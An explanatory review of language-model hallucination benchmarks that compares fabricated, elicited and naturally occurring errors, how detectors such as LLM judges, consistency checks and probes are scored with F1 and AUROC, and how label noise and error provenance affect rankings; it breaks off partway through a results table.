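# Induced and naturally occurring hallucinations in language model benchmarks, and what each shows about detectors

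## What hallucination benchmarks contain and how detectors are scored

A hallucination is language-model output that is false or that its given source does not support. A hallucination detector scores or labels outputs as hallucinated or not. Developers use detectors to hold back doubtful answers and to guard software that acts on a model's output. Researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of outputs labeled correct or incorrect. Some benchmark builders write incorrect outputs on purpose, some set up conditions in which a model is likely to make mistakes, and some search ordinary outputs for mistakes. This choice may affect a detector's score and its rank among other detectors.

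*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in its instructions to ChatGPT to demonstrate how to write a false answer. The example has a short passage about Zilpo Road, a byway that starts south of Morehead, Kentucky. According to the passage, drivers reach the byway by U.S. Highway 60, the historic Midland Trail. The question is which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road and is also known as Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false answer supplied in the example is U.S. Highway 70.

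Two more hypothetical wrong answers show the alternatives. In the first, a researcher asks a model the question but withholds the passage. The model can rely only on its memory of the training data, and it replies "U.S. Highway 23". The model made this mistake itself, but the researcher set up the conditions for it. In the second, a model receives the passage and the question together, as it would in an ordinary question-answering product, and replies that the road is U.S. Highway 60, which meets the byway in the centre of Morehead. The highway is right, but the byway starts south of the town. An annotator would have to compare the reply with the passage to find the error.

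### Fabricated, elicited and natural errors

Highway 70 is a fabricated error, which someone created on purpose by editing a correct text or telling a model to write a false one. Highway 23 is an elicited error, a mistake a model made under conditions that a researcher arranged or selected to cause it. Both kinds are called induced errors. The misplaced junction is a natural error, a mistake found afterwards in output that a model produced under a task's ordinary conditions.

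Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a survey of detection benchmarks, make the same divisions by provenance, calling the three kinds natural, semi-natural and synthetic. They treat provenance as independent of labelling, so a benchmark of natural errors may be labelled carefully or carelessly. In their account, natural data reflect the failures of the task itself, but the rate and form of the errors are hard to control. Semi-natural data over-represent whatever failures result from the conditions set up to induce errors. Synthetic data let a builder fix the number and type of errors, but the errors may reflect the procedure used to make them.

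Researchers disagree about which hallucinations to call natural. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 24 models without giving them the supporting Wikipedia passage. They classified the resulting dataset, PsiloQA, as natural because nobody had inserted the errors. A year later Belikova and Rykov, who had both worked on PsiloQA, classified it as semi-natural. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, use a stricter definition. They reserve "authentic" for replies to questions that real users asked for their own purposes, and call a benchmark "simulated" if its builders took or wrote the questions themselves. Much of what other writers call natural would presumably count as simulated under this definition.

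Selecting questions by how a model answered them further blurs the line between elicited and natural errors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan et al., 2026) uses "organic" for errors that a model makes when nobody has injected them or prompted for them. The paper applies the word to its own benchmark, TRIVIA+, although the benchmark includes only questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The model's text is unchanged, but the mix of questions is no longer that of the original task. It seems best to treat the difference between elicited and natural errors as a matter of degree. Both are much more clearly distinct from fabricated errors, which a model produces by following an instruction rather than by making a mistake.

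### What one benchmark item holds

The simplest benchmark item, as Ren and colleagues describe it, consists of a user's query, a model's response and a label. Belikova and Rykov add evidence and write the item as (x, y, E, ℓ), where x is the input, y is the output, E is the evidence against which a judge checks the output, and ℓ is the label. The evidence may be a document supplied with the question, material retrieved by a search, or world knowledge as of some date. It can support a statement, contradict it or leave it undetermined.

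An answer can be checked for faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied source, or for factuality, which is agreement with the facts of the world. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with questions about the Olympic Games. In one example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 summer games took place in Cape Town and asks where they took place according to the document. A model that replies "Paris" is factual but unfaithful. In another, a user asks for the latest summer games, and a model whose training data ended in September 2023 names Tokyo. By late 2024 that answer was out of date, and so not factual.

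Bang and colleagues define a hallucination as output that departs from the model's input or its training data, so they do not count the Tokyo answer, which agrees with the training data. This definition makes sense for a developer who wants to know why a model failed. It is harder to apply in a detection benchmark, because annotators can rarely search a model's training data and usually have only a passage or a reference answer to compare with. The broader definition, which counts both false and unsupported answers, better fits what annotators can check.

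With elicited errors, a detector may be given evidence that the answering model never saw. In the Highway 23 case, the benchmark can include the Kentucky passage for the detector to read, but the model answered without it. The answer conflicts with the passage, but not because the model misread it. Good results on such items show that a detector can compare an answer with a text, but not how well it would catch errors by a model that had the text and misstated it.

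Labels also differ in how much text they cover. A response-level label applies to the whole output, a span-level label marks particular words, and a claim-level label judges each assertion after the output has been split into separate claims. In the example of the misplaced junction, a response-level label marks the entire reply as hallucinated, even though the highway is correct. Benchmark builders must also decide how to treat refusals. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets using one procedure, labels each response correct, hallucinated or abstaining, and drops the abstentions before scoring.

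### What the detectors read

Four families of detector recur in the literature, and the signal that each one reads is the easiest way to tell them apart.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether an output is hallucinated. It uses only the text of the question, the answer and, where the benchmark provides it, the evidence. It needs no task-specific training and no access to the model that wrote the answer.

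A consistency detector samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), an early example, relies on the idea that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, whereas invented facts vary between samples. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures disagreement in meaning, so two wordings of the same answer do not count as a conflict. The method groups the samples by meaning, takes the share p of samples in each group, and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p. If nine samples in ten give Highway 60 and one gives Highway 70, the entropy is 0.33 (in natural logarithms). If the ten split evenly over five different highways, it is 1.61. The method targets only what the paper calls confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. If a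 model gives the same wrong highway every time, the entropy is zero and the method misses the error.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses a linear probe as a baseline. The language model stays frozen, and the probe computes σ(w·u), where u is the activation vector at one layer and one position in the text, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The position may be near the end of the answer or before it begins, in which case the probe estimates the risk of an error before the model has written anything.

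A fine-tuned detector is a language model trained further on labelled examples to recognise hallucinations. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained one on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, in which human annotators marked the errors. The detector reads the document, question and answer together and marks the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the document does not support. Like a judge, it reads only text, but it has been trained on examples of the benchmark's errors.

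Li, Fang and colleagues also test detectors outside these four families, which read the probabilities a model assigned to its own words. A judge or a fine-tuned detector can assess any finished text, whoever wrote it, but a consistency detector depends on the model that is supposed to have produced the answer. This difference matters for induced errors. When a benchmark pairs a question with a fabricated answer, fresh samples from the model show how sure it is about the question and whether the fabricated answer matches what it would have written. They cannot show whether the model was guessing when it wrote "Highway 70", because the model never wrote that answer. Probes have much the same problem, because the activations on a fabricated answer come from a model processing text that someone else wrote.

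*Grounding Probes* (2026) deliberately takes its probe's activations from a separate observer model that reads the response, so the probe works whichever model wrote the text. Belikova and Rykov caution that substituting another model for the one that wrote the text changes the signal, and that researchers should report it as a different measurement. They add that more supervision often makes a detector more accurate on data like its training data but less portable to other models, domains and label definitions. Probes and fine-tuned detectors both learn from labelled errors, so the way those errors were produced affects them more than other kinds of detector.

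### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Imagine a benchmark of 100 items, of which 35 are hallucinated. Its prevalence, the share of hallucinated items, is 0.35. A detector flags 41 of them, with these results:

| | Hallucinated | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 28 | 13 |
| Not flagged | 7 | 52 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, 28/41, or 0.683. Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags, 28/35, or 0.8. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and equals 2tp/(2tp + fp + fn), where tp is the number of hallucinations flagged, fp the number of correct items flagged, and fn the number of hallucinations missed. Here F1 is 56/76, or 0.737.

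F1 does not count the 52 correct items that the detector rightly left unflagged, so the score depends on which class a researcher treats as the one to be found. If the task were to find the correct answers, F1 for the same table would be 104/124, or 0.839.

F1 also depends on prevalence, and a detector that does no work at all shows how much. Suppose it flags every item in a benchmark of n items with prevalence p. It catches all pn hallucinations, misses none, and wrongly flags the (1 − p)n correct items. Then

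F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p).

Flagging every item gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of items that are hallucinated. According to Chen and colleagues, that share is 50% in the question-answering part of HaluEval, 35% in TRIVIA+ and 29.1% in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so flagging everything would give F1 scores of 0.667, 0.519 and 0.451 respectively. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that an uninformative classifier, one that gives every item the same score, maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. This makes 2p/(1 + p) the natural zero point for an F1 score. An F1 of 0.65 is below it on a balanced benchmark but well above it on TRIVIA+.

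Prevalence also affects the F1 of a useful detector. The one in the table flags 80% of hallucinations and 20% of correct answers. If those rates stay fixed while the prevalence rises to 0.5, its F1 rises from 0.737 to 0.8. In a product where 5 outputs in 100 are hallucinated, it would flag 4 of the 5 along with 19 of the 95 correct ones. Precision would drop to 4/23, or 0.174, and F1 to 0.286.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated item above a random correct one, with ties counted as half. The table gives a rough AUROC if a flag counts as a score of 1 and no flag as 0. Pairing each hallucinated item with each correct one makes 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs. The detector flags only the hallucinated item in 28 × 52 = 1,456 of them. It gives both items the same score in another 728, which count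 as half and add 364. The total is 1,820 out of 2,275, an AUROC of 0.80. A detector that flags everything ties on every pair and gets 0.5, which is chance.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) chose AUROC as the main metric in *PARALLAX* because it needs no decision threshold and does not depend on the balance of classes, which differs considerably among the six datasets they compare. AUROC does not change when a benchmark contains more hallucinations of the same kind, but it rises if the hallucinations are easier to spot or the correct answers look less like them. It also does not show where to set the threshold, which anyone who deploys a detector has to decide.

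### Why a score belongs to a pair

Belikova and Rykov put the general point in a formula. The score of a detector d on a benchmark B is

S(d; B) = 𝔼[ μ(ℓ̂, ℓ) ], with ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E)).

The detector receives an input, an output and the evidence. The operation Π converts its response into the form the benchmark requires, for instance by applying a threshold or by turning flagged words into a single label for the whole answer. The metric μ compares the resulting label ℓ̂ with the benchmark's label ℓ, and 𝔼 is the average over items drawn from the benchmark's own distribution. As written, the formula fits accuracy, which is an average over single items. F1 is a ratio of totals and AUROC is an average over pairs, but both also depend on the detector and the distribution of items, so the argument applies to them too.

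The benchmark's builders chose the distribution, the labels, the conversion and the metric, and changing any of these can change the score even if the detector stays the same. Whether hallucinations were induced or occurred naturally affects the distribution, because it determines which errors appear and how often.

A made-up example shows how the mix of errors in a benchmark can change a ranking. Detector A catches 95% of blatant errors, such as a wrong highway number, and 40% of subtle ones, such as a misplaced junction. Detector B catches 80% of blatant errors and 70% of subtle ones. Both raise false alarms at the same rate. On a benchmark where 90% of the errors are blatant, A has a recall of 0.895 and B has 0.79. Where only 20% are blatant, A's recall falls to 0.51 and B's to 0.72, so B ranks higher. If B were worse than A on both types of error, changing the mix could still change both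 scores, but it could not reverse the ranking.

### Construct validity and external validity

The conclusions a score can support depend on its validity, a concept that machine-learning researchers have borrowed from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it targets. For a detector, that phenomenon is recognizing errors. If wrong answers in a benchmark tend to be longer than right ones, a detector that has only learned to flag long answers will score well, and the score will lack construct validity. External validity concerns "how well benchmark performance translates to real-world settings" (*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, 2024).

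Usage varies, and Bean and colleagues treat relevance to real settings as one aspect of construct validity, but the two are worth separating because either can fail while the other holds. A detector may recognise wrong highway numbers and still be of little help in a product whose model gets the numbers right but other details wrong. A detector that flags long answers might work quite well in a product where wrong answers also tend to be long, though it recognises no errors in the benchmark or the product. Benchmark builders often do not check for either kind of validity. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% with a comparison to a more realistic setting.

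*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the conditions for drawing different conclusions from a benchmark score. A measured score is a good estimate of the expected score on more items of the same sort if the test items are independent of the detector, randomly sampled and numerous. The number of items matters because with only 35 hallucinated items, a recall of 0.8 has a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way. Claims about other datasets also require performance to stay stable when the data change, and claims about the task in general require the benchmark to represent that task. A fine-tuned detector tested on held-out items from the benchmark that supplied its training data can meet all the basic conditions. But the same procedure produced the training and test items, so the result is no evidence about errors that arise in other ways.

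Freiesleben and Zezulka also find that rankings can be more stable than scores. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known image-classification benchmark, by copying the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order. Rankings also held on newer image collections that differ more from the original. A developer choosing between two detectors needs only the ranking to hold, but one deciding whether a detector is reliable enough to use also needs the scores to hold. The analogy with images is imperfect because image classifiers all work from the same pixels, whereas a judge uses text, a consistency detector compares samples and a probe uses activations. A change in the origin of the errors can therefore help one family of detectors while hurting another.

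## How induced hallucinations are made

Some benchmark builders fabricate errors by replacing single words in a correct text or having a language model write whole false answers. Others elicit errors from a model by choosing difficult questions or withholding information.

### Replacing words in a correct text

*A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dataset called HADES. The team first asked annotators to mark errors in text written by GPT-3, an early large language model, but the annotators struggled to agree without an original to compare it with. The team then altered Wikipedia articles instead, so that annotators could compare each changed word with the one it replaced.

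The procedure leaves the first two sentences of a passage unchanged and hides random words in the rest. It skips punctuation and function words, and treats a name such as San Diego as one unit. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then supplies replacements from its ten most likely candidates, excluding the original word. The procedure makes 20 altered versions of each passage and keeps the one that another model, GPT-2, rates most fluent. In one altered passage, a Colombian cyclist who raced from 1985 to 1987 "was born in April, 1992", where the original word was "died".

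BERT had no instruction to write anything false, and some of its replacements kept the original meaning, as when "employed by" replaced "working in". In the early rounds, annotators labeled about 90% of the changes as hallucinations. To balance the classes, the team trained a detector on the labels collected so far and used its predictions to choose what to annotate next. After 14 rounds, hallucinations made up 54.5% of the 10,954 items on which annotators reached consensus.

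The label still depends a good deal on the kind of word replaced. More than 90% of the named entities in HADES are hallucinations, compared with about a third of the verbs, presumably because a verb often has a near-synonym and a name rarely does. A simple classifier using features such as part of speech and BERT's probability for the word reached 62% accuracy, compared with 72% for a fine-tuned BERT that read the whole passage. Part of a detector's score on HADES may therefore come from recognizing which words are risky to replace.

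### Asking a model for a false answer

For HaluEval, Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of questions, dialogues and news summaries from existing collections, all with right answers. They gave ChatGPT the question, the supporting passage and the right answer, and told it to write a plausible but factually incorrect answer. The instruction for questions listed four ways to go wrong: contradict the passage, misunderstand the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion the passage does not support. It also told ChatGPT to make the false answer no more than about five words longer than the right one.

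ChatGPT wrote two candidates for each example, one after receiving the whole instruction at once and the other after receiving it in stages over a conversation. To filter them, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to choose "the best and correct answer" and showed it examples in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Both candidates in the real items were supposed to be false, so the team expected ChatGPT to pick the one closer to the truth, which would be harder to detect. This process produced 30,000 fabricated hallucinations.

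If ChatGPT failed to follow the instruction and wrote a correct candidate, the filter would tend to choose it, and the benchmark would label it a hallucination. The paper describes no later step that checks whether the chosen answers are false. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the generated samples depends on how well ChatGPT follows a complex instruction, and that the samples still need quality control.

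Hossain, Ray Choudhury and Alhoori (2025), in *SciHallu*, used a selection rule that favours large departures from the source text, unlike HaluEval's filter, which favours near misses. They had GPT-4o-mini write five altered versions of each of 66,552 paragraphs from research papers. For paragraphs meant to contain hallucinations, they favoured fluent versions whose meaning was far from that of the original paragraph and the paper's abstract.

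In SciHallu, GPT-4o-mini also made small, harmless edits to the correct items, so both classes contain machine-edited text. In HaluEval's 30,000 task examples, by contrast, ChatGPT wrote only the false answers, so a detector could in principle score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. SciHallu removes that shortcut but may create another. It kept the correct versions closest to the abstract and the false ones furthest from it, so a detector may be able to score well just by measuring similarity to the abstract.

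### Planting errors of a chosen type

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to model fabricated errors on the mistakes language models actually make. They first measured which details models got wrong when describing people and other subjects, and found high error rates, particularly for numbers and dates. From these results they derived three kinds of alteration: giving one entity a fact that belongs to another, changing a number, and inventing a detail.

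HaluCheck is a benchmark of 42,980 pairs of factual and hallucinated samples in English and Chinese. To build it, three language models from different developers altered Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions, with instructions to make the errors obvious, moderate or subtle. In an obvious case, Red Axes, an Israeli music duo formed in 2010, became a Norwegian duo formed in 1985. In a subtle one, a song's 29 weeks on the charts became 28. The models recorded each original phrase and its replacement, so the location and correction of each of these errors are known. All three models then scored each altered text, and the team kept only those that all three rated highly.

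About 15,000 of the pairs come from records of AI agents, models that plan tasks and call software tools. For these pairs, the procedure changes one turn and updates the later turns to match. In one example, a database returns an author's ID as 5, but in the altered version the agent reports it as 8. A detector has to find the mismatch and trace any later errors back to that turn.

A planted error may be easier or harder to detect than intended. On the factual texts, the 14 models that Qiu and colleagues tested caught an average of 87.5% of the obvious cases, 76.7% of the moderate ones and 81.6% of the subtle ones. The subtle cases were easier than the moderate ones, possibly because a subtle passage can contain several changes. The passage about the song has six, and a detector needs to notice only one to flag the whole text.

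### Drawing out genuine mistakes

A builder who elicits errors does not know in advance which outputs will be wrong, so someone has to label them afterwards. The advantage is that the model makes the errors itself. PsiloQA is a fairly pure example of this approach, because Rykov and colleagues simply withheld the supporting passage. A model that remembers the fact will still answer correctly, so the right and wrong answers come from the same procedure and should be similar in style.

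TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) is harder to classify because studies use it in two ways. It consists of 817 questions built on common misconceptions. A question in this style might ask whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Many people believe it does, and a model trained on their writing may repeat the claim. If a researcher puts the question to a model and labels its reply, any error is elicited. But the benchmark also supplies false answers written by people, and detection studies often use these fabricated errors instead of a model's replies.

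The source of the answers could matter a great deal for a consistency detector, which compares each answer with fresh samples from the model under test. If the model consistently answers that knuckle-cracking is harmless, its samples will contradict a human-written false answer, and the detector will catch the error easily. If the model's samples repeat the misconception, the detector will miss it, as it misses any error that a model repeats consistently. A TruthfulQA score is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports where the answers came from.

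Builders can also elicit errors by choosing questions that real users have already asked. Zhu, Yang and Sun (2024) built *HaluEval-Wild* from about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. They found 4,270 replies containing phrases such as "I'm sorry, but", which they took as a sign that the query was difficult. They trained a classifier on those queries and an equal number of others, then used it to pick out 8,067 queries from the whole collection. GPT-4 sorted the queries into five types, and two experts checked the sorting. The team also tried the queries on Alpaca, a weak early model, and dropped any that it answered without hallucinating. They continued until they had 100 queries of each type.

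ChatGPT often apologises because it cannot or should not do what the user asked, which doesn't mean it is likely to state a falsehood. Three of the five query types reflect this: requests for images, sound or video; requests for information a model could not have, such as live news; and requests for inappropriate content. Zhu and colleagues count a reply as free of hallucination if it states that the model cannot fulfil the request. On many of these items, a detector would therefore have to recognise that a model had overstated its abilities, a very different task from checking a highway number against a passage. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on challenging queries may not reflect the breadth of everyday use.

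HaluEval-Wild supplies queries and reference answers, so anyone testing a detector must first collect replies from a model. The choice of model greatly affects how many replies contain hallucinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, Alpaca hallucinated on 99.2% of the 500 queries and GPT-4-Turbo on 18.64%. Alpaca's high rate is unsurprising given how the team selected the queries. A detector that flagged every reply would have an F1 of 0.996 on Alpaca's replies and 0.314 on GPT-4-Turbo's.

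Besides its 30,000 fabricated items, HaluEval has a smaller elicited part. Li and colleagues sampled three ChatGPT replies to each of 52,000 general queries, kept the 5,000 queries whose replies differed most, and had three people label a reply to each. They found hallucinations in 977 of the replies, or 19.5%. Choosing queries by disagreement tends to leave out mistakes that ChatGPT makes every time, which are also the mistakes that a consistency detector misses. Results reported "on HaluEval" might come from either part, and the two contain quite different errors.

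### Why builders induce errors

The most obvious reason to induce hallucinations is cost. Qiu and colleagues observe that natural hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model and are expensive to annotate. If 5% of a product's outputs are hallucinated, a benchmark builder has to label about 20,000 outputs to find 1,000 hallucinations. The elicited part of HaluEval used queries chosen to produce hallucinations, and it still took 15,000 human judgements to find 977. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's 30,000 fabricated hallucinations with no human labelling.

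Fabricating hallucinations also lets benchmark builders choose how many items of each class to include, so they can avoid the imprecise scores that come from having only a few dozen hallucinations. Liu and colleagues gave a similar reason for balancing the classes in HADES.

A builder who planted an error also knows where it is and what kind it is, which makes controlled experiments possible. In *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024) took 51 five-sentence summaries of customer-service conversations and replaced one sentence at a time with a false version. GPT-4 rated the summaries for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Its average rating was 4.90 for the originals, 3.23 with one contradictory sentence and 2.26 with two. When the false versions added an unsupported fact instead of changing an existing one, the ratings fell less, to 4.13 and 3.15. GPT-4 was therefore less sensitive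 to additions than to contradictions in these summaries. This would be hard to show with natural errors, because no one could hold the rest of the summary fixed.

Another advantage of an automatic procedure is that it can keep generating new items, as Qiu and colleagues point out. This helps because a public benchmark's items may end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test. A detector can't score well on new items by remembering them, but if it was trained on earlier output from the same procedure, it may still have learned what the procedure's errors look like.

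Jing and colleagues also defended the use of fabricated errors. They worked at the travel company Expedia with text from its own products, and had too few natural hallucinations to test on. They agreed that natural errors are more valuable, but argued that the developers of a well-designed system will rarely have enough of them early on and should evaluate it anyway. They noted that software developers routinely invent test cases. Their argument seems right, though limited in scope. A detector that misses a wrong price planted in a hotel summary has a fault worth knowing about, whether or not a model would have made that mistake.

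They also argued that their conclusions could still generalise, partly because some of the planted errors were tricky enough to mimic natural ones. In one pair, the original sentence said that a pending card charge "will be dropped automatically" and the altered one said that it would not be. GPT-4 gave both the top rating. This failure shows that the error was hard to detect, but models may still seldom make errors like it. Qiu and colleagues also concede that constructed errors may differ from natural ones, but they test this more directly by checking whether scores on HaluCheck correlate with scores on sets that they regard as natural.

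### Wrong labels

A model told to write something false may fail to do so. How many of these failures remain in a benchmark depends on the task and on whether anyone checks. Qiu and colleagues manually inspected 100 samples from each part of HaluCheck and judged the planted changes valid in about 98% of the factual texts, 92% of the English agent records and 84% of the Chinese ones. For SciHallu, three experts reviewed 3,407 versions that an automatic check had marked as doubtful, and rejected 129.

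HaluEval's instructions may also have produced true answers that are labeled as hallucinations. Of its 10,000 fabricated answers to questions, 5,102 are of the type that is too general or too specific, and such answers can be true. For example, "a federal highway" would be a poor reply to the question about Zilpo Road, but it is true and the passage supports it. A detector that correctly accepted it under the definition of hallucination used here would be marked wrong. It is unclear how many of the 5,102 are like this, since the instructions also required the answers to be incorrect.

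The supposedly correct items can be wrong too. One of HaluEval's instructions for summaries includes a news story about a neglected chameleon found at a place called Marl Park. The example of a hallucinated summary places the animal in a Cardiff park, and the example of a correct one says it was found in Cardiff Bay. The story as printed there never mentions Cardiff, so both summaries add a location that the source doesn't supply. Reference summaries of news articles come from journalists who knew more than the article says, so a benchmark builder who treats those summaries as correct also treats their unsupported details as correct.

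Jing and colleagues treated summaries and property descriptions written by language models in production as correct, though these could contain natural hallucinations. When they split the texts into 1,393 single sentences, GPT-4 gave 6.8% of them the lowest possible rating. They attribute this mainly to the sentences being incomplete out of context, which is plausible, but some may have contained real errors. The model that wrote the property descriptions was also free to choose expressive adjectives, but under the rating instructions, an adjective with no basis in the source was inaccurate. A judge that followed the instructions would therefore mark down text labelled correct in the benchmark.

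The effect of wrong labels can be worked out if they fall at random. Let a be the share of items labelled hallucinated that are really correct, and b the share of items labelled correct that really contain an error. Suppose a detector flags a share t of real hallucinations and a share f of really correct items. It will then flag (1 − a)t + af of the items labelled hallucinated and bt + (1 − b)f of those labelled correct. The gap between these two rates is

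(1 − a − b)(t − f).

With perfect labels, a detector that flags 80% of hallucinations and 20% of correct items has a gap of 0.6 between the two rates. If 10% of the hallucinated labels and 5% of the correct labels are wrong, the gap shrinks to 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51. The distance between the detector's AUROC and 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. Random label noise lowers the scores of all useful detectors and brings them closer together, but it does not change their expected order by AUROC.

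Wrong labels in fabricated sets are unlikely to be random. HaluEval's filter would favour supposed hallucinations that happen to be true, because they look right. An accurate LLM judge would accept these answers and be marked wrong, while a detector that had only learned to flag ChatGPT's style would reject them and be marked right, so the better detector could rank lower. Other researchers have since measured such stylistic clues in HaluEval.

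### Whether planted errors resemble mistakes

Even with perfect labels, the maker of a fabricated benchmark decides which errors it contains. In HaluEval's dialogue part, 8,330 of the 10,000 hallucinations replace the true entity with a highly similar one, such as naming Steven Spielberg instead of Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. A detector that is good at checking names will score well there, even if it is poor at noticing false explanations of why something happened. HaluCheck bases its error types on a study of real errors, which is a clear improvement. But its makers still set how often each type occurs, and the study covered descriptions of individual people and things, where errors in names and numbers are easy to count.

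The hallucinations were also written under different conditions. When ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers, it was given the right answer and a length limit. Asked about a politician's party, it wrote "Labour Party" in place of the correct "Conservative". In the elicited part of the same benchmark, a user asked ChatGPT for the oldest photo of a cat. ChatGPT first wrote that there was no definitive answer, then offered an 1840 daguerreotype called "Cat with Blue Ribbon", named the photographer and described the cat's pose. The annotators marked the title, photographer and date as hallucinated. Two examples prove little, but a detector could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other, because the first requires a single fact and the second requires it to recognize false details in a longer, partly hedged answer.

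Some falsehoods that models are instructed to write are unlike anything a working system would produce. Jing and colleagues asked GPT-4o to subtly add new, unrelated information to sentences from travel summaries. In one sentence, it compared a satisfied customer's contentment to Jane Goodall's after her research on chimpanzees. In another, it compared a cold, stagnant swimming pool to the baths of ancient Rome. GPT-4 detected both additions, and Jing and colleagues suggested that such sentences might be more useful for research on humour.

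Automatic quality checks catch only some of this. Qiu and colleagues compared HaluCheck's altered and original texts by perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. In English, the altered texts averaged 12.14 and the originals 11.05, and in Chinese the averages were almost identical. This suggests that the altered texts read about as fluently as the originals. But a fluent error, such as the comparison about Roman baths, may still be one that no model would make unprompted.

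Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic errors are less intricate and ambiguous than natural ones, and suggest adding genuine errors in future work. They left genuine errors out partly because judging them is more subjective, and partly because they did not want to claim that published papers contained mistakes when they might not. Liu and colleagues had earlier had a similar problem with GPT-3's text, when annotators who had no original to consult could not agree on what was wrong.

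## How naturally occurring hallucinations are collected and labelled

As with elicited errors, someone has to read a model's outputs to find natural errors, usually without a corrected version to compare them with. Some researchers run models on standard tasks and have people mark the outputs, while others mark conversations that a chat service has already logged.

### Running models on standard tasks

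In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 on three tasks that required the models to rely on material supplied with the prompt. For question answering, the models received questions about daily life from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and were told to answer using only three retrieved passages. For data-to-text writing, they wrote an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from its Yelp record and up to three customer reviews. For summarisation, they summarised news articles. Each of the six models gave one response to each of 2,965 inputs, for a total of 17,790. The prompts were plain and did not encourage mistakes.

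Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field read each source alongside all six responses. They marked any words that the source did not support, and labelled each marked span as a conflict if it contradicted the source or baseless if it added something the source lacked. They also labelled each span as evident or subtle, which made four types in all. In one item, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model advised booking between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures", which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. The model had merged two neighbouring facts, an error that is harder to notice than replacing Highway 60 with Highway 70.

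Niu and colleagues set a rule that a detail missing from the source counts as a hallucination even if it may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They also count it as a hallucination when a response treats an empty field in a business record as "no". Both kinds of span have an extra tag, so users with a different definition can remove those spans and get a somewhat different benchmark from the same responses.

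Overall, 43.1% of the responses contain at least one hallucination. The rate is 68.6% for data-to-text writing, 29.1% for question answering and about 30% for summaries. Annotators found hallucinations in 66% of Mistral 7B's responses but only 14% of GPT-4's.

### Labelling logged conversations

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthenHallu, from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of one million conversations that people had with 25 chat models between April and August 2023. The users, not researchers, chose the questions.

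The team kept only English conversations with exactly two exchanges. They removed any that had redacted names, unsafe content, duplicate or empty text, or a query shorter than 3 words or longer than 156. About 48,000 conversations remained. They then grouped the opening queries by similarity into 45 clusters and dropped the clusters that mostly contained requests for stories or code, because such output is hard to judge objectively. That left about 25,600 conversations in 24 clusters. They took conversations from each cluster in proportion to its size, choosing those nearest the centre. A cluster of 2,062, for example, supplied 32. The final benchmark has 400 conversations, or 800 query-response pairs.

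Three annotators independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and the lead annotator settled their disagreements. A single annotator then labelled the other 200. Of the 800 responses, 251 (31.4%) contain a hallucination. Of these, 157 conflict with facts, 85 with the user's input and 9 with something the model itself had written. In one factual conflict, a model denied that an object falling from 100 metres lands with the same energy it would gain from being lifted to that height.

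Some of the input conflicts are not hallucinations under a narrower definition that counts only false or unsupported output. In one, a user asked how to make a drug and the model described the drug instead. The annotators marked the reply as a hallucination because it did not answer the question, though the description may well have been accurate. If all 85 input conflicts were like this, the prevalence of hallucinations under the narrower definition would be 20.8%.

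### How prompted models did on AuthenHallu

Ren and colleagues asked six open-weight models to label each response, giving them only the query and the response. The table adds a false-alarm rate, calculated from the published precision and recall, which is the share of correct responses that a model flagged. The last row shows the scores of a detector that flags every response.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | False alarms | F1 |
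|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 63.3% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 63.9% |
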